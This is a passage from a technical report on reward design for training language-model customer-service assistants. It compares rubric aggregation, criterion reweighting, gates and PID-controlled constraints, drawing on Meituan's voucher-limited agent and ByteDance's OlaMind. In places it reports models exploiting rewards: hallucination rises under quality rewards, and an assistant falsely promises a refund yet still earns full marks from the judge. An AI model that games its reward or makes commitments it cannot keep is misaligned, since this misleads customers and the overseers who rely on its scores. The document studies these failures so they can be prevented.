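ByteDance's single rating for the whole rubric is an example of implicit aggregation, in which the reward is $J(x, y; R_x)$, the judge's score for reply $y$ to request $x$ under that request's rubric $R_x$. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* points out that implicit aggregation avoids a separate call for each criterion. With six criteria, scoring 16 replies takes 16 calls instead of 96.

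In the medical experiment above, this rule matched the rewritten groups on both measures, and its results varied less between runs. It also beat the weighted sum in general dialogue. In science, where criteria concern steps such as deriving a threshold energy, the rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness. This rule and the others that kept the original criteria separate recovered at most 3.2.

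A good judge may give more weight to A's unverified lookup than to B's blunt tone, or it may rate A higher because A sounds kinder. Before training starts, the developer has to test the judge on many pairs like A and B, including the tool logs. Implicit aggregation is the only rule in this section with a direct test in customer service, because the ByteDance assistant was trained this way. A developer could also multiply the rating by a gate computed in code, so that a high rating can't make up for a skipped check.

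### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

The weights in a rubric describe what the developer wants, but the judge's accuracy also affects how much each criterion counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ as its average score on replies that truly meet it minus its average score on replies that don't. On average, meeting the criterion raises the weighted sum by $w_k \Delta_k$, rather than by the weight $w_k$ itself.

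Suppose a judge passes 80% of the replies that explain the refusal properly and 40% of those that don't. A proper explanation then raises the chance of passing by 40 percentage points, so the criterion's 3 points add an average of only 1.2 to the reward. If the same judge passes 95% of sympathetic replies and 5% of the others, sympathy's 2 points add an average of 1.8. Sympathy then affects the reward more than the explanation does, even though the developer gave it less weight.

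In tests with Mistral-7B as the judge, the average gain of a yes/no verdict was 0.71, with a standard deviation of about 0.37 across criteria. Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the true labels, which a developer normally wouldn't have. With the judge's raw confidence scores, rescaling reduced the share of groups in exactly the right order from 75.3% to 70.3%.

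To explain this, they split the difference between two replies' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B_{ij}$ is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain. $G_{ij}$ comes from unequal gains, and $E_{ij}$ contains the judge's remaining errors. Rescaling removes $G_{ij}$, but it also divides each criterion's errors by its gain, so a gain of 0.4 makes them 2.5 times as large. Unequal gains can also help when the better reply happens to meet the criteria that the judge scores most decisively. The raw scores put 99.0% of pairs in the right order when $G_{ij}$ favoured the better reply and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

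One method limits extreme scores but leaves the gains unchanged. It sorts all the confidence scores in a group of replies into a low and a high cluster, takes the median of each, and cuts off anything outside those two values. This prevents one very confident verdict from outweighing several ordinary ones. Training Mistral-7B on writing tasks with this method raised its WritingBench score from 43.3 to 52.2, compared with 48.5 using the judge's probabilities and 45.8 using raw scores.

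This makes the sum more accurate but doesn't prevent compensation. Fan and colleagues define the correct order of replies by how many criteria each one meets. Reply A meets four and reply B meets two, so even a method that worked perfectly by their measure would put A first. They also found that a benchmark's official weights sometimes worsened the ranking, but this is weak evidence against weights because an order based on counting favours equal weights.

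### Weights that change during training

A criterion can also lose its influence when all the replies in a group get the same verdict on it. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often this happens on 1,300 requests from HealthBench and a set of questions about images. For models that had not yet trained on the rubrics, about half of the criteria, carrying 45% to 51% of the weight, were met by every reply in a group or by none. About half of the criteria with the highest weights also failed to distinguish between the replies.

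Their method, POW3R, moves weight toward criteria on which the replies differ. It works in these steps:

1. Calculate the share of replies $p_j$ that meet each criterion, and the variance $v_j = p_j(1 - p_j)$, which is largest when half of them do.
2. Take $g_j = \sqrt{v_j + \epsilon}$ and divide it by the weighted average of $g$ in the criterion's category. This gives a ratio $\rho_j$.
3. Blend the ratio with 1, so that the factor is $(1 - \lambda) + \lambda \rho_j$, and keep it within fixed limits.
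4. Average the result with the factor from earlier rounds, and multiply the criterion's original weight by it in the next round.

Each category keeps its share of the reward. Suppose the procedure category in the refund case contains the identity check (weight 5) and the lookup (weight 4), and every reply finds the right order but only half verify the customer. If we ignore the small constant $\epsilon$, the ratios are 1.8 for the identity check and 0 for the lookup. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the factors are 1.4 and 0.5, so the weights become 7 and 2 before smoothing and limits. The identity check then makes up 78% of the category's weight, up from 56%.

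A criterion that every reply meets adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO cancels that amount. Moving weight away from this criterion therefore changes the advantages only by changing the balance among the criteria that still vary. In the example, the identity check gains influence relative to the tone criteria in other categories. If the rubric had only the identity check and the criterion that every reply meets, the advantages would not change.

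POW3R did best in 24 of 30 comparisons across several models and measures, and it matched the ordinary rubric reward in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. Tyagi and colleagues tested it on medical questions and questions about images, not on service tasks. A related method, DIVA, uses the variances alone as weights, according to *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026). This would discard the company's own view of which rules matter.

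Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, move weight toward criteria that the replies meet poorly. They estimate how well a group of replies satisfies each criterion, on a scale $P_k$ from 0 to 1, counting the replies with high rewards more heavily. The new weights are

$$w_k' \propto w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma = 2$ by default, rescaled so that their total stays the same. The method improved the average over six benchmarks of general and science tasks by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights. In one comparison, the share of good scores on hard criteria rose from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the share on easy criteria hardly changed (88.6% and 88.2%). The replies also became shorter, which saved far more time than the extra 36 milliseconds of calculation cost.

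In service work, this rule could weaken a requirement just because the assistant usually follows it. Suppose seven of eight replies verify the customer's identity, seven find the right order, and half meet each of the other criteria. If all the replies count about equally, the identity check's share of the positive weight drops from 31% to about 4%. The one reply that skipped the check could then earn a positive advantage through slightly better wording. The benchmarks of Huang and colleagues don't measure rare but serious failures like this. Developers who use the method should keep essential rules out of the reweighting. POW3R also lowers the weight of a criterion that nearly every reply meets, but its limits keep the weight from falling as far.

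When every reply in a group fails a criterion, POW3R lowers the criterion's weight and Focal Reward raises it. If the verdicts are yes or no, raising the weight has no effect in that group, and no other choice of weights can help until at least one reply succeeds. *CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general agents and also favours unmet criteria, acknowledges that such a criterion gives no signal. Its reweighting raised a smoothed evaluation score from about 0.70 to 0.75 in the runs it reports.

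### Normalising each objective separately

GRPO also discards some information when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose there are two replies and two yes/no rewards, and the first reply earns neither reward. The advantages are the same whether the second reply earns one reward or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, calculate a separate advantage for each reward and then add them:

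$$A_i = \sum_n w_n\, \frac{r_{n,i} - \text{mean}(r_n)}{\text{std}(r_n)}$$

A final step normalises the results across the whole training batch. In the example, earning both rewards now gives twice the advantage of earning one. The method also distinguishes between two replies that reach the same total through different combinations of rewards, unless the separate advantages cancel.

Their first experiment is the closest of these studies to service work, because it trained models to call tools. One reward scored the tool calls and the other checked the format of the output. The results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, averaged over five runs, were:

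| Model and method | Average accuracy | Multi-turn accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 2.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 2.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 3.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 4.6% | 82.2% |

The gains are consistent but small, and accuracy in multi-turn conversations, which service work requires, was still below 5%. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO was not a substitute, since the smaller model then never learned the required format.

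Normalising each objective separately doesn't prevent compensation either. If the identity check, the lookup and the remaining 7 points for the reply are three equally weighted objectives in the refund case, Reply A gets −1.00, +0.58 and +0.87, for a total of +0.45. Reply B gets +1.00, +0.58 and −1.57, for a total of +0.01. Reply A fails the identity check but still scores higher before the final normalisation. GDPO keeps a large difference on one objective from masking a small one on another, but the developer still needs a separate rule for essential requirements.

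### When a gate is worth its cost

The experiments, including the result for hard gating, initially seem to count against gates. Huang and colleagues also trained three models with a veto based on hard rules. The models averaged 40.2, 53.7 and 61.4. All three scored higher than they did without training, but 3 to 5 points lower than with a weighted sum using the best fixed weights, which gave 43.5, 58.6 and 66.4.

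A gate worked better in mathematics, where it raised accuracy, the more important objective, although more answers exceeded the length limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying under the limit. The limit was much easier to learn, and halving the weight of its reward barely changed how often the model exceeded it. They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of the answers were over the limit.

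A program checked both conditions in that experiment, and the model could already solve about half of the problems, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures. The weaker results came from general, medical, writing and legal tasks, where language models judged the replies and average quality mattered more than any one rule. None of these studies varied the accuracy of the check alone, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

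Strict rules can also work with little training signal. In the medical experiment that merged all the criteria into one, every reply got the same reward in about two thirds of the groups of replies. The trained model still matched the other grouped versions on appropriateness and scored only 1.5 points lower on coverage.

For a service assistant, this favours a gate on a few rules that must always hold, such as the identity check, provided code can verify them from the tool log. The developer should first measure how often the assistant passes. If it almost never does, ordinary fine-tuning on correct conversations can raise the rate before reinforcement learning begins. Yu and colleagues kept only training cases in which at least one of eight replies got no credit on an essential criterion. The developer should also require at least one passing reply, because a case provides no training signal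 under a gate if every reply fails.

Tone and completeness are better scored with a weighted sum, groups or an overall rating, where an occasional wrong verdict does limited damage. There is little direct evidence from service tasks for any of this. Zhang, Song and colleagues withheld credit for steps with unmet prerequisites in simulated customer service, but their comparison was about where in the conversation to apply the credit. Nobody in the studies above trained the same service assistant with and without a gate, so a company would need to run that comparison itself and count the skipped checks as well as the average reward.

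## Holding a cost or a rule to a fixed limit

A gate suits an action that the assistant must never take, such as opening an order without an identity check. It doesn't suit vouchers, which are sometimes the right answer to a ruined meal but which a food-delivery company can't afford to give in every dispute. Suppose the company accepts vouchers in at most 30% of disputes. With a weighted sum, it would have to express that limit as points deducted per voucher, and nobody knows in advance what deduction would keep vouchers to 30%.

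OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of test environments from 2019, came with a similar example about a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car may earn the most by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained training, the developer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

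### A penalty that follows the limit

Let $J_R$ be the assistant's average reward, $J_C$ the share of disputes in which it issues a voucher, and $\delta$ the limit. The aim is to make $J_R$ as large as possible while keeping $J_C \le \delta$. The Lagrangian form turns this into a single expression with an adjustable penalty $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\text{assistant}}\ J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - \delta)$$

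Training alternates between updating the assistant under the current penalty and changing the penalty in proportion to the excess, $J_C - \delta$. The penalty rises when the assistant issues too many vouchers and falls when the assistant is under the limit, but it never goes below zero.

This simple update tends to overshoot. The penalty keeps rising for as long as the voucher rate is above the limit, so it peaks just as the rate gets back there. The rate then drops too far, the penalty shrinks, and the cycle starts again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw such swings in simulated robots that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. They replaced the update with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering:

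$$\lambda_k = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k)$$

$\Delta_k = J_{C,k} - \delta$ is the current excess. $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ is the running total of past excesses, and $D_k = \max(0, J_{C,k} - J_{C,k-1})$ is the latest rise in the rate. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. Using only the $I_k$ term gives the simple update.

In an invented example of one update, the limit is 30%, the voucher rate has just risen from 33% to 36%, and the running total was 0.20.

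| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional ($K_P = 5$) | 5 × 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Integral ($K_I = 1$) | 1 × (0.20 + 0.06) | 0.26 |
| Derivative ($K_D = 5$) | 5 × 0.03 | 0.15 |
| New penalty | | 0.71 |

A voucher now raises the total reward in training only if it adds more than 0.71 to the rest of the reward. If the rate falls to 29% at the next step, the terms become −0.05, 0.25 and 0, and the penalty drops to 0.20. With the integral term alone, the penalty would have been 0.26 and then 0.25, so it would have risen little after the breach and barely fallen afterwards. In the robot experiments, the proportional term removed most of the swings, and the derivative term prevented overshoot.

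A cost that comes in amounts, such as reply length, needs to be defined with some care. *LACONIC* (2026) held a language model to a token budget and first tried a cost equal to the relative difference between the reply's length and the budget. This cost is negative for replies under the budget, so the model gains from every token it saves, even when it is already well under the limit. Early in training, its replies became very short and useless. Clipping the cost prevented this.

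### Meituan's food-delivery assistant

Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, applied this idea to customer service in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). Their method, InteractCS-RL, trains an assistant to handle complaints about late, damaged, missing or wrong orders. The assistant can't refund or redeliver anything. At each turn, it writes out its reasoning and a reply, and either continues the chat or issues a voucher, which it may do once per conversation.

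A language model plays the customers. The researchers drew 43 customer profiles from anonymised conversations. Each profile describes how much the customer talks, how readily they give information, how they deal with conflict and how stable their mood is. Each customer also has a demand. Some insist on a full refund, some prefer a refund but will negotiate, some will take any compensation, and some only want the company to acknowledge the problem.

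The reward has three parts:

- **Outcome.** When the conversation ends, the simulated customer gives a satisfaction score.
- **Principles.** After every turn, a judge scores the assistant 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four principles. They ask whether the turn suits this type of customer, fits the stage of the conversation, is brief and truthful, and follows the business rules, for instance by not offering a voucher before the facts are clear.
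- **Vouchers.** A turn that issues a voucher loses $\lambda$.

For turn $t$ of conversation $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = \text{Norm}\bigl(R^{\text{outcome}}_i + R^{\text{principles}}_{i,t} - \lambda\, v_{i,t}\bigr)$$

where $v_{i,t}$ is 1 if the assistant issues a voucher in that turn and 0 otherwise, and Norm is GRPO's normalisation. In one published example, the assistant offers an angry customer a $10 coupon without finding out what went wrong. The judge gives that turn 0 on three of the four principles, so it loses credit even before the voucher penalty.

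The penalty starts at 0 and can't exceed 5. Gao, Zhang and colleagues add the controller's terms to the previous penalty, whereas Stooke and colleagues compute a new penalty from them. As Gao, Zhang and colleagues' formula is written, the proportional term therefore accumulates over time, as the simple update does, and the integral term accumulates twice. That could bring back some of the swings the controller is meant to prevent.

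The assistant was tested on 80 simulated customers, three times each. In the hard setting, more customers were uncooperative, and most insisted on a refund. Satisfaction is scored from 1 to 5.

| | Satisfaction, hard | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Vouchers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 2.13 | 77.5% | 2.27 | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
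| InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B before training | 1.88 | 37.9% | 2.09 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned on real conversations | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The larger model stayed under the 30% limit in both settings and had the most satisfied customers. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 selected conversations had made that model more generous with vouchers, which fits the researchers' argument that models trained to imitate human agents also copy their needless concessions. Four much larger models, including GPT-4.1, issued vouchers in 70% to 94% of conversations. That comparison is not quite fair, because the published instructions require the assistant to control costs but don't include the 30% limit.

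The 7B model exceeded the limit in both settings. In the hard setting it issued 74 vouchers in 240 conversations, two over the limit, which could easily be chance. In the easy setting it issued 83, which was 11 over, probably because more of the customers there will accept a voucher instead of insisting on a refund. The controller holds the rate to the limit for the mix of customers used in training, and a different mix can raise the rate again. The test also used a different language model to play the customers.

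### What each part of the reward contributed

To separate the effects, the researchers retrained the 7B model with parts of the method removed. These versions differ only in how they treat vouchers:

| Voucher penalty | Voucher rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adaptive, without the PID controller | 34.5% | between 2.52 and 2.74 |
| Adaptive, with the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

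The fixed penalty was too high, so the assistant issued fewer vouchers than the company allowed, and its customers were the least satisfied. But the researchers report only one fixed value, and a lower one might have brought the voucher rate close to 30%. The result therefore shows that the controller avoids the search for a suitable penalty, not that a fixed penalty can't work.

The voucher rates are firmer evidence than the satisfaction scores. The full version's satisfaction score had a standard deviation of about 0.10 between test runs, and the scores in the table span only 0.22. Oddly, the assistant with no penalty gave more vouchers but pleased customers less. The penalty may have pushed the assistant to solve problems by talking, or the difference may be noise.

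The principles had a separate effect on the logic of each conversation, which a judge scored out of 12 for things like following the procedure and reading the customer correctly. The full version scored 10.07, and removing the principles while keeping the rest lowered this to 9.56. Training on the principles alone, with no outcome score or voucher penalty, gave a slightly higher logic score of 10.21, but satisfaction was only 2.42. The voucher rate was 41.2% even though one principle forbids premature vouchers, so a rule about when a voucher is justified evidently doesn't limit how many the assistant gives.

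All of these scores come from language models, which can miss violations. In one published conversation, a customer complains about dry food, refuses to send a photo and demands a refund. The trained 7B assistant answers, "I will initiate the refund process immediately", although it cannot issue refunds. The grading rules deduct a point for refund promises, but the judge gave the conversation 12 out of 12 for logic. The voucher rate doesn't count such promises either, so an assistant could stay within its voucher limit while making commitments that cost the company more.

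### When normalisation weakens the penalty

An adaptive penalty only works if raising it changes what the assistant learns, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can prevent that. Suppose four conversations are equal except that one includes a voucher. That conversation's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 5.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked out the general case. If the developer combines reward and penalty before normalising, the penalty's effective weight is

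$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_C}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of the cost within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined score. The weight therefore shifts from group to group. Their remedy is to normalise the reward and each cost separately, as GDPO does, before applying the penalties. InteractCS-RL combines them first. It normalises over all turns, so the cancellation is rarely complete, but its controller may have had less influence than the formula suggests.

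Girgis and colleagues tested the remedy on a driving benchmark, with limits that required the model to obey each of three safety rules 99% of the time. The main test score runs from 0 to 1:

| Training | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 |
| Score drops to zero if any rule is broken | 0.612 |
| Fixed weights, chosen with care | 0.623 |
| Adaptive penalties, combined before normalising | 0.743 |
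| Adaptive penalties, normalised separately | 0.774 |

The adaptive penalties did clearly better than the fixed weights and the gate, but the best model still stayed on the road in only 92.8% of test scenes, well short of 99%. Setting a limit in training therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will meet it on new cases.

### When the judge misreads the rate

Code can count vouchers exactly, but many limits, such as allowing hallucinations in at most 5% of replies, depend on a judge. If the judge overstates the true rate by $b$, the controller will hold the true rate to $\delta - b$ instead of the limit $\delta$.

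*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes a case in which a judge's errors made a fixed limit impossible to meet. The experiments trained a small model that reads images and text, with limits of 10% on helping with harmful requests and 10% on refusing harmless ones. The judge counted refusals in 18% of harmless cases when the true figure was 2%. Meeting the limit by the judge's count would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, so the penalty for refusing kept growing and made the model reluctant to refuse harmful requests too.

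Han corrected the judge's scores using about 200 labelled answers per question. With this correction and separate normalisation, the model helped with 4.8% of harmful requests, compared with 7.6% without the correction and 8.9% with no limits. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, still within their limit. When reward and penalty were normalised together, the penalty rose but the model helped with 10.2% of harmful requests, so the limit did not reduce harmful help. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the task is very different from customer service, but the correction is cheap enough for a service company to copy.

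### Averages and single cases

A limit on an average doesn't control which customers get the vouchers. The assistant could meet the 30% limit by compensating the people who argue longest and turning away those whose food never came. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, describe a similar problem with agents that work under different budgets for tokens or tool calls. If training pools the budgets, an agent can overspend on tight ones and offset this by underspending on generous ones, so they learned a separate penalty for each budget. A delivery company could likewise set separate limits for missing orders and for complaints about taste.

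Their results also show that an adaptive penalty isn't always best. They measured how far each method fell short of the best success rate within budget, averaged over all their tests. A learned penalty for going over budget fell short by 7.5 percentage points, while a plain gate on the budget fell short by only 3.3. Combining a learned penalty with one that grows with the overspend did best, at 2.9. No method kept every run within budget. A fixed score of −1 for every overspend generally produced the fewest violations but fell short by 6.0 points, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit.

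The controller is of little use for a rule that allows no exceptions. The limit would be zero, so the excess could never be negative and the running total would never shrink. Under the simple update, the penalty could only rise until it reached its cap, and it would then stay fixed. A gate expresses such a rule more directly.

The penalty also applies only during training. The deployed assistant has learned to issue vouchers in about 30% of disputes like those it trained on, but it has no count of how many it has issued that day. If the company must not exceed its voucher budget, its software has to count the vouchers and block further ones when the budget runs out.

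## Training on all the objectives together: a deployed customer-service model

At ByteDance, Gao and colleagues trained an assistant, OlaMind, on every objective of customer service and then tested it with real customers. They used a weighted sum of up to nine rewards, one of which came from a rubric. The weights were fixed, and the researchers set no limits like the one Meituan placed on vouchers. They introduced the safety rewards only after the assistant had learned to give good service.

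### The benchmark's overall score

The researchers measured progress with OlaBench, their benchmark of cases from ByteDance's service conversations. It covers three settings. In the first, the assistant answers from question-and-answer pairs returned by a search. In the second, it carries out one step of a fixed workflow. In the third, it decides whether to call a tool, for example to look up an account penalty or file an appeal.

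The published overall scores fit a plain average of five measures. If $Q$, $P$ and $T$ are the average marks for dialogue quality, compliance and tool use (from 1 to 5), and $K$ and $H$ are the percentages of cases with a business risk and with a hallucination, the score is

$$S = \frac{20Q + 20P + 20T + (100 - K) + (100 - H)}{5}$$

The final OlaMind has marks of 4.03, 4.19 and 4.11, a risk rate of 8.7% and a hallucination rate of 19.7%, which gives

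$$\frac{80.6 + 83.8 + 82.2 + 91.3 + 80.3}{5} = 83.64$$

GPT-5.2 scored 70.58 and Gemini 3 Pro 70.84.

By this formula, a gain of 0.25 in dialogue quality makes up for hallucinations in another 5% of the test cases. The benchmark therefore allows gains on one objective to offset losses on another, as a weighted-sum reward does. Delay doesn't affect the score. Of OlaMind's 12.8-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, 4.8 points come from its lower risk rate, 2.6 from dialogue quality and 1.7 from compliance. The large share from risk is unsurprising, because ByteDance trained OlaMind to avoid these particular risks and the general-purpose models had no such training.

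### Learning from expert conversations

Reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already gives some good replies. ByteDance has records of its best human agents' conversations, but the records are noisy, and training a model to copy the agents' replies directly was unstable. So the researchers had strong general-purpose models read each conversation and write down how the agent might have reasoned and what strategy they followed, such as comforting the customer first or asking for a missing detail. The researchers asked for strategies that would also work in other situations.

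They trained one model on 185,000 of these records and the starting model for reinforcement learning on 363,000 examples. The reasoning is a reconstruction, since nobody recorded what the agents were thinking. Training on it did not by itself make a model safe. In an earlier version of the paper, the model trained on 185,000 records hallucinated in 52.5% of the hallucination test cases.

The examples for the starting model put the reasoning either before or after the reply. A model that replies first can answer the customer immediately, and the company can cut off the reasoning that follows, but the model no longer works through the problem before it answers.

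### First stage: service quality

The first reinforcement learning stage used GRPO on about 52,000 requests, with 16 replies to each. Each reply received four rewards: the marks for dialogue quality, compliance and tool use, and the judge's single rating on the rubric for that request. All four rewards lie between 0 and 1 after rescaling.

The four rewards overlap considerably. The rubric rating covers dialogue quality, compliance and tool use, and the tool-use mark also covers compliance with the service policy. A forbidden promise can therefore lower three of the four rewards. Unlike the others, the rubric has criteria specific to each request, such as which tool the model should use to transfer a customer who asks about a shop.

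The judge is also instructed to compare replies on compliance and tool use, giving a 5 only to a reply that is "fully compliant and best among responses". This suits GRPO, which learns from differences within a group, but it makes an average mark of 4.19 harder to interpret, because each mark depends partly on the other replies in the group. A serious privacy or safety breach gets the lowest mark, but this lowers only one or two of the rewards and doesn't cancel the others.

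For the largest model, the two stages had these effects:

| | Dialogue quality | Hallucination rate | Points these two add to the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first stage | 3.28 | 23.7% | 28.4 |
| After the first stage | 4.25 | 38.1% | 29.4 |
| After the second stage | 4.03 | 19.7% | 32.2 |

The first stage greatly improved the assistant's dialogue quality but also made it much more likely to hallucinate. When the two measures are combined, the increase in hallucination offset nearly three quarters of the gain in dialogue quality.

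The scale for dialogue quality probably explains part of this. It rewards empathy, varied wording, initiative and anticipating the customer's needs, but factual accuracy isn't a criterion at any of its five levels. An assistant that volunteers more advice can score higher, but it also has more chances to invent something.

The rubrics didn't prevent the rise in hallucination, although at least some of them penalised inventions such as made-up knowledge-base entries. Because the judge gives one rating for the whole rubric, a charming reply with a false detail can still score well. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to too much exploration in the first stage, and found that most of the faults corrected in the second stage were overcommitment and factual errors.

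### Second stage: risk, hallucination, length and rules

Before the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model again, on 250,000 examples of higher quality. They then ran GRPO on another 52,000 requests with five more rewards:

| Reward | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue quality | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Tool use | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Rubric rating | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Avoiding business risk | 0 to 1 | 1 |
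| Matching set rules | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Correct format | 0 or 1 | 0.2 |
| Length | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| Hallucination | −1 or 0 | 3 |

The total ranges from −4 at worst to 6.2 at best, and the rubric accounts for 1 of those 10.2 points. In the first stage, it would account for a quarter of the range if the weights there were also equal.

The length reward is a linear penalty. A penalty of this kind on long replies can be written as

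$$L = -\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{n - a}{b - a}\right)\right)$$

where $n$ is the reply's length, $a$ is the length at which the penalty begins and $b$ is the length at which it reaches −1. With $a = 100$ tokens and $b = 200$, for example, a reply of 150 tokens loses half a point. If a mark of 1 becomes 0 and a mark of 5 becomes 1, that equals two steps on one of the judge's scales. Extra sentences then have to earn something to be worth their length, which the rubric in Ryu and colleagues' medical experiment didn't require.

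The weight of 3 on hallucination is large enough to reverse the order of typical replies. Suppose one reply is warm and fluent but invents a deadline, which the judge misses, giving the reply 5 on all four service scales. Another reply is plain and correct and gets 3 on all four. After rescaling, the first stage would have given them 4 points and 2 points, so training would have favoured the warm reply. In the second stage, the warm reply loses 3 points for the hallucination and ends with 1, while the plain one keeps its 2. With a weight of 1, the warm reply would still have scored higher, with 3 points to 2.

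A large weight also magnifies the hallucination detector's mistakes. ByteDance's detector was right on 82.6% of its annotated cases. At that rate, it would misjudge about three replies in a group of 16, and each mistake shifts a reply's reward by 3 points. The true number could be higher or lower, since replies in training differ from the annotated ones.

The detector is a fine-tuned model. The researchers sent each case it labelled clean to other strong language models, and if those also labelled it clean, it became a clean training example. People reviewed the cases the detector flagged, and either confirmed the hallucination and noted the reason or marked the case as a false alarm. The researchers then retrained the detector on the results and repeated the process. This uses people's time efficiently and provides difficult examples of honest replies. But if the detector and the other models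 all miss a hallucination, no person reviews it, and it enters the training data labelled as clean.

The second stage also penalized drift from the reference model ten times as strongly as the first. This stage roughly halved the hallucination rate, to 19.7%, and brought the risk rate to 8.7%, but dialogue quality fell by 0.22.

The new rewards may not be the only reason for that fall. The first-stage model reasons before it replies, while the second-stage model normally replies first to save time. Replying before reasoning could have lowered dialogue quality even if the rewards had stayed the same.

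The earlier version of the paper separates the second round of fine-tuning from the reinforcement learning that followed. It used a similar sequence of stages, a reward without a rubric, and a weight of 5 on hallucination:

| | Dialogue quality | Business-risk rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first reinforcement stage | 4.18 | 14.7% | 28.3% |
| After the second fine-tuning | 3.76 | 16.6% | 23.7% |
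| After the second reinforcement stage | 4.19 | 6.0% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning on better examples reduced hallucination a little but worsened safety and dialogue quality. Reinforcement learning produced most of the safety improvement, and dialogue quality recovered fully. The second reinforcement learning stage also reduced hallucination in smaller models, from 36.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 33.7% to 15.9% for Qwen3-14B.

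### One stage or two

Combining all the rewards in a single reinforcement learning stage gave an overall score of 80.70, compared with 83.64 for two stages. One plausible reason is that a heavy penalty for hallucination teaches an unskilled model to say little, because that is the easiest way to avoid inventing anything. If the model first learns to serve customers well, training can reinforce its better replies once the penalty is added. But the two-stage version also includes the second round of fine-tuning, so the 2.9-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of reward order.

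*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on training a general-purpose model, reports a partly similar choice. Every reinforcement stage trains instruction following, human preferences and tool use together, and later stages add safety. Training one capability alone often led the model to exploit that capability's reward and get worse at things the stage didn't cover. OlaMind's first stage fits this description fairly well, since hallucination had no reward of its own and increased. Neither project compared different orders of stages, so a developer can't tell from them whether safety should come second or only needs to come before the end.

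### What the rubric contributed

Removing the rubric rating from the reward had these effects:

| | All rewards | Without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 83.64 | 81.88 |
| Compliance | 4.19 | 4.10 |
| Tool use | 4.11 | 3.90 |

The drop in tool use accounts for 0.84 of the 1.76 points lost, and the drop in compliance for 0.36. The remaining half point, roughly, comes from dialogue quality, risk and hallucination. Tool use probably fell most because a general instruction only tells the judge to check whether the right tool was used, whereas a rubric can name the tool that the request needs.

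The earlier version of the paper tested removing other rewards. One was the comparison reward, which came from a judge that compared each reply with a reference reply. The last column gives the share of test replies that a judge rated better than the reference minus the share it rated worse.

| Reward removed | Dialogue quality | Business-risk rate | Hallucination rate | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
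| None | 4.19 | 6.0% | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Dialogue quality | 3.87 | 7.1% | 10.5% | 24.7% |
| Comparison | 4.08 | 6.3% | 8.8% | −6.6% |
| Business risk | 4.13 | 16.4% | 10.0% | 33.5% |
| Hallucination | 4.08 | 6.5% | 21.3% | 32.2% |

Without the comparison reward, the judge preferred the reference reply more often than the assistant's.

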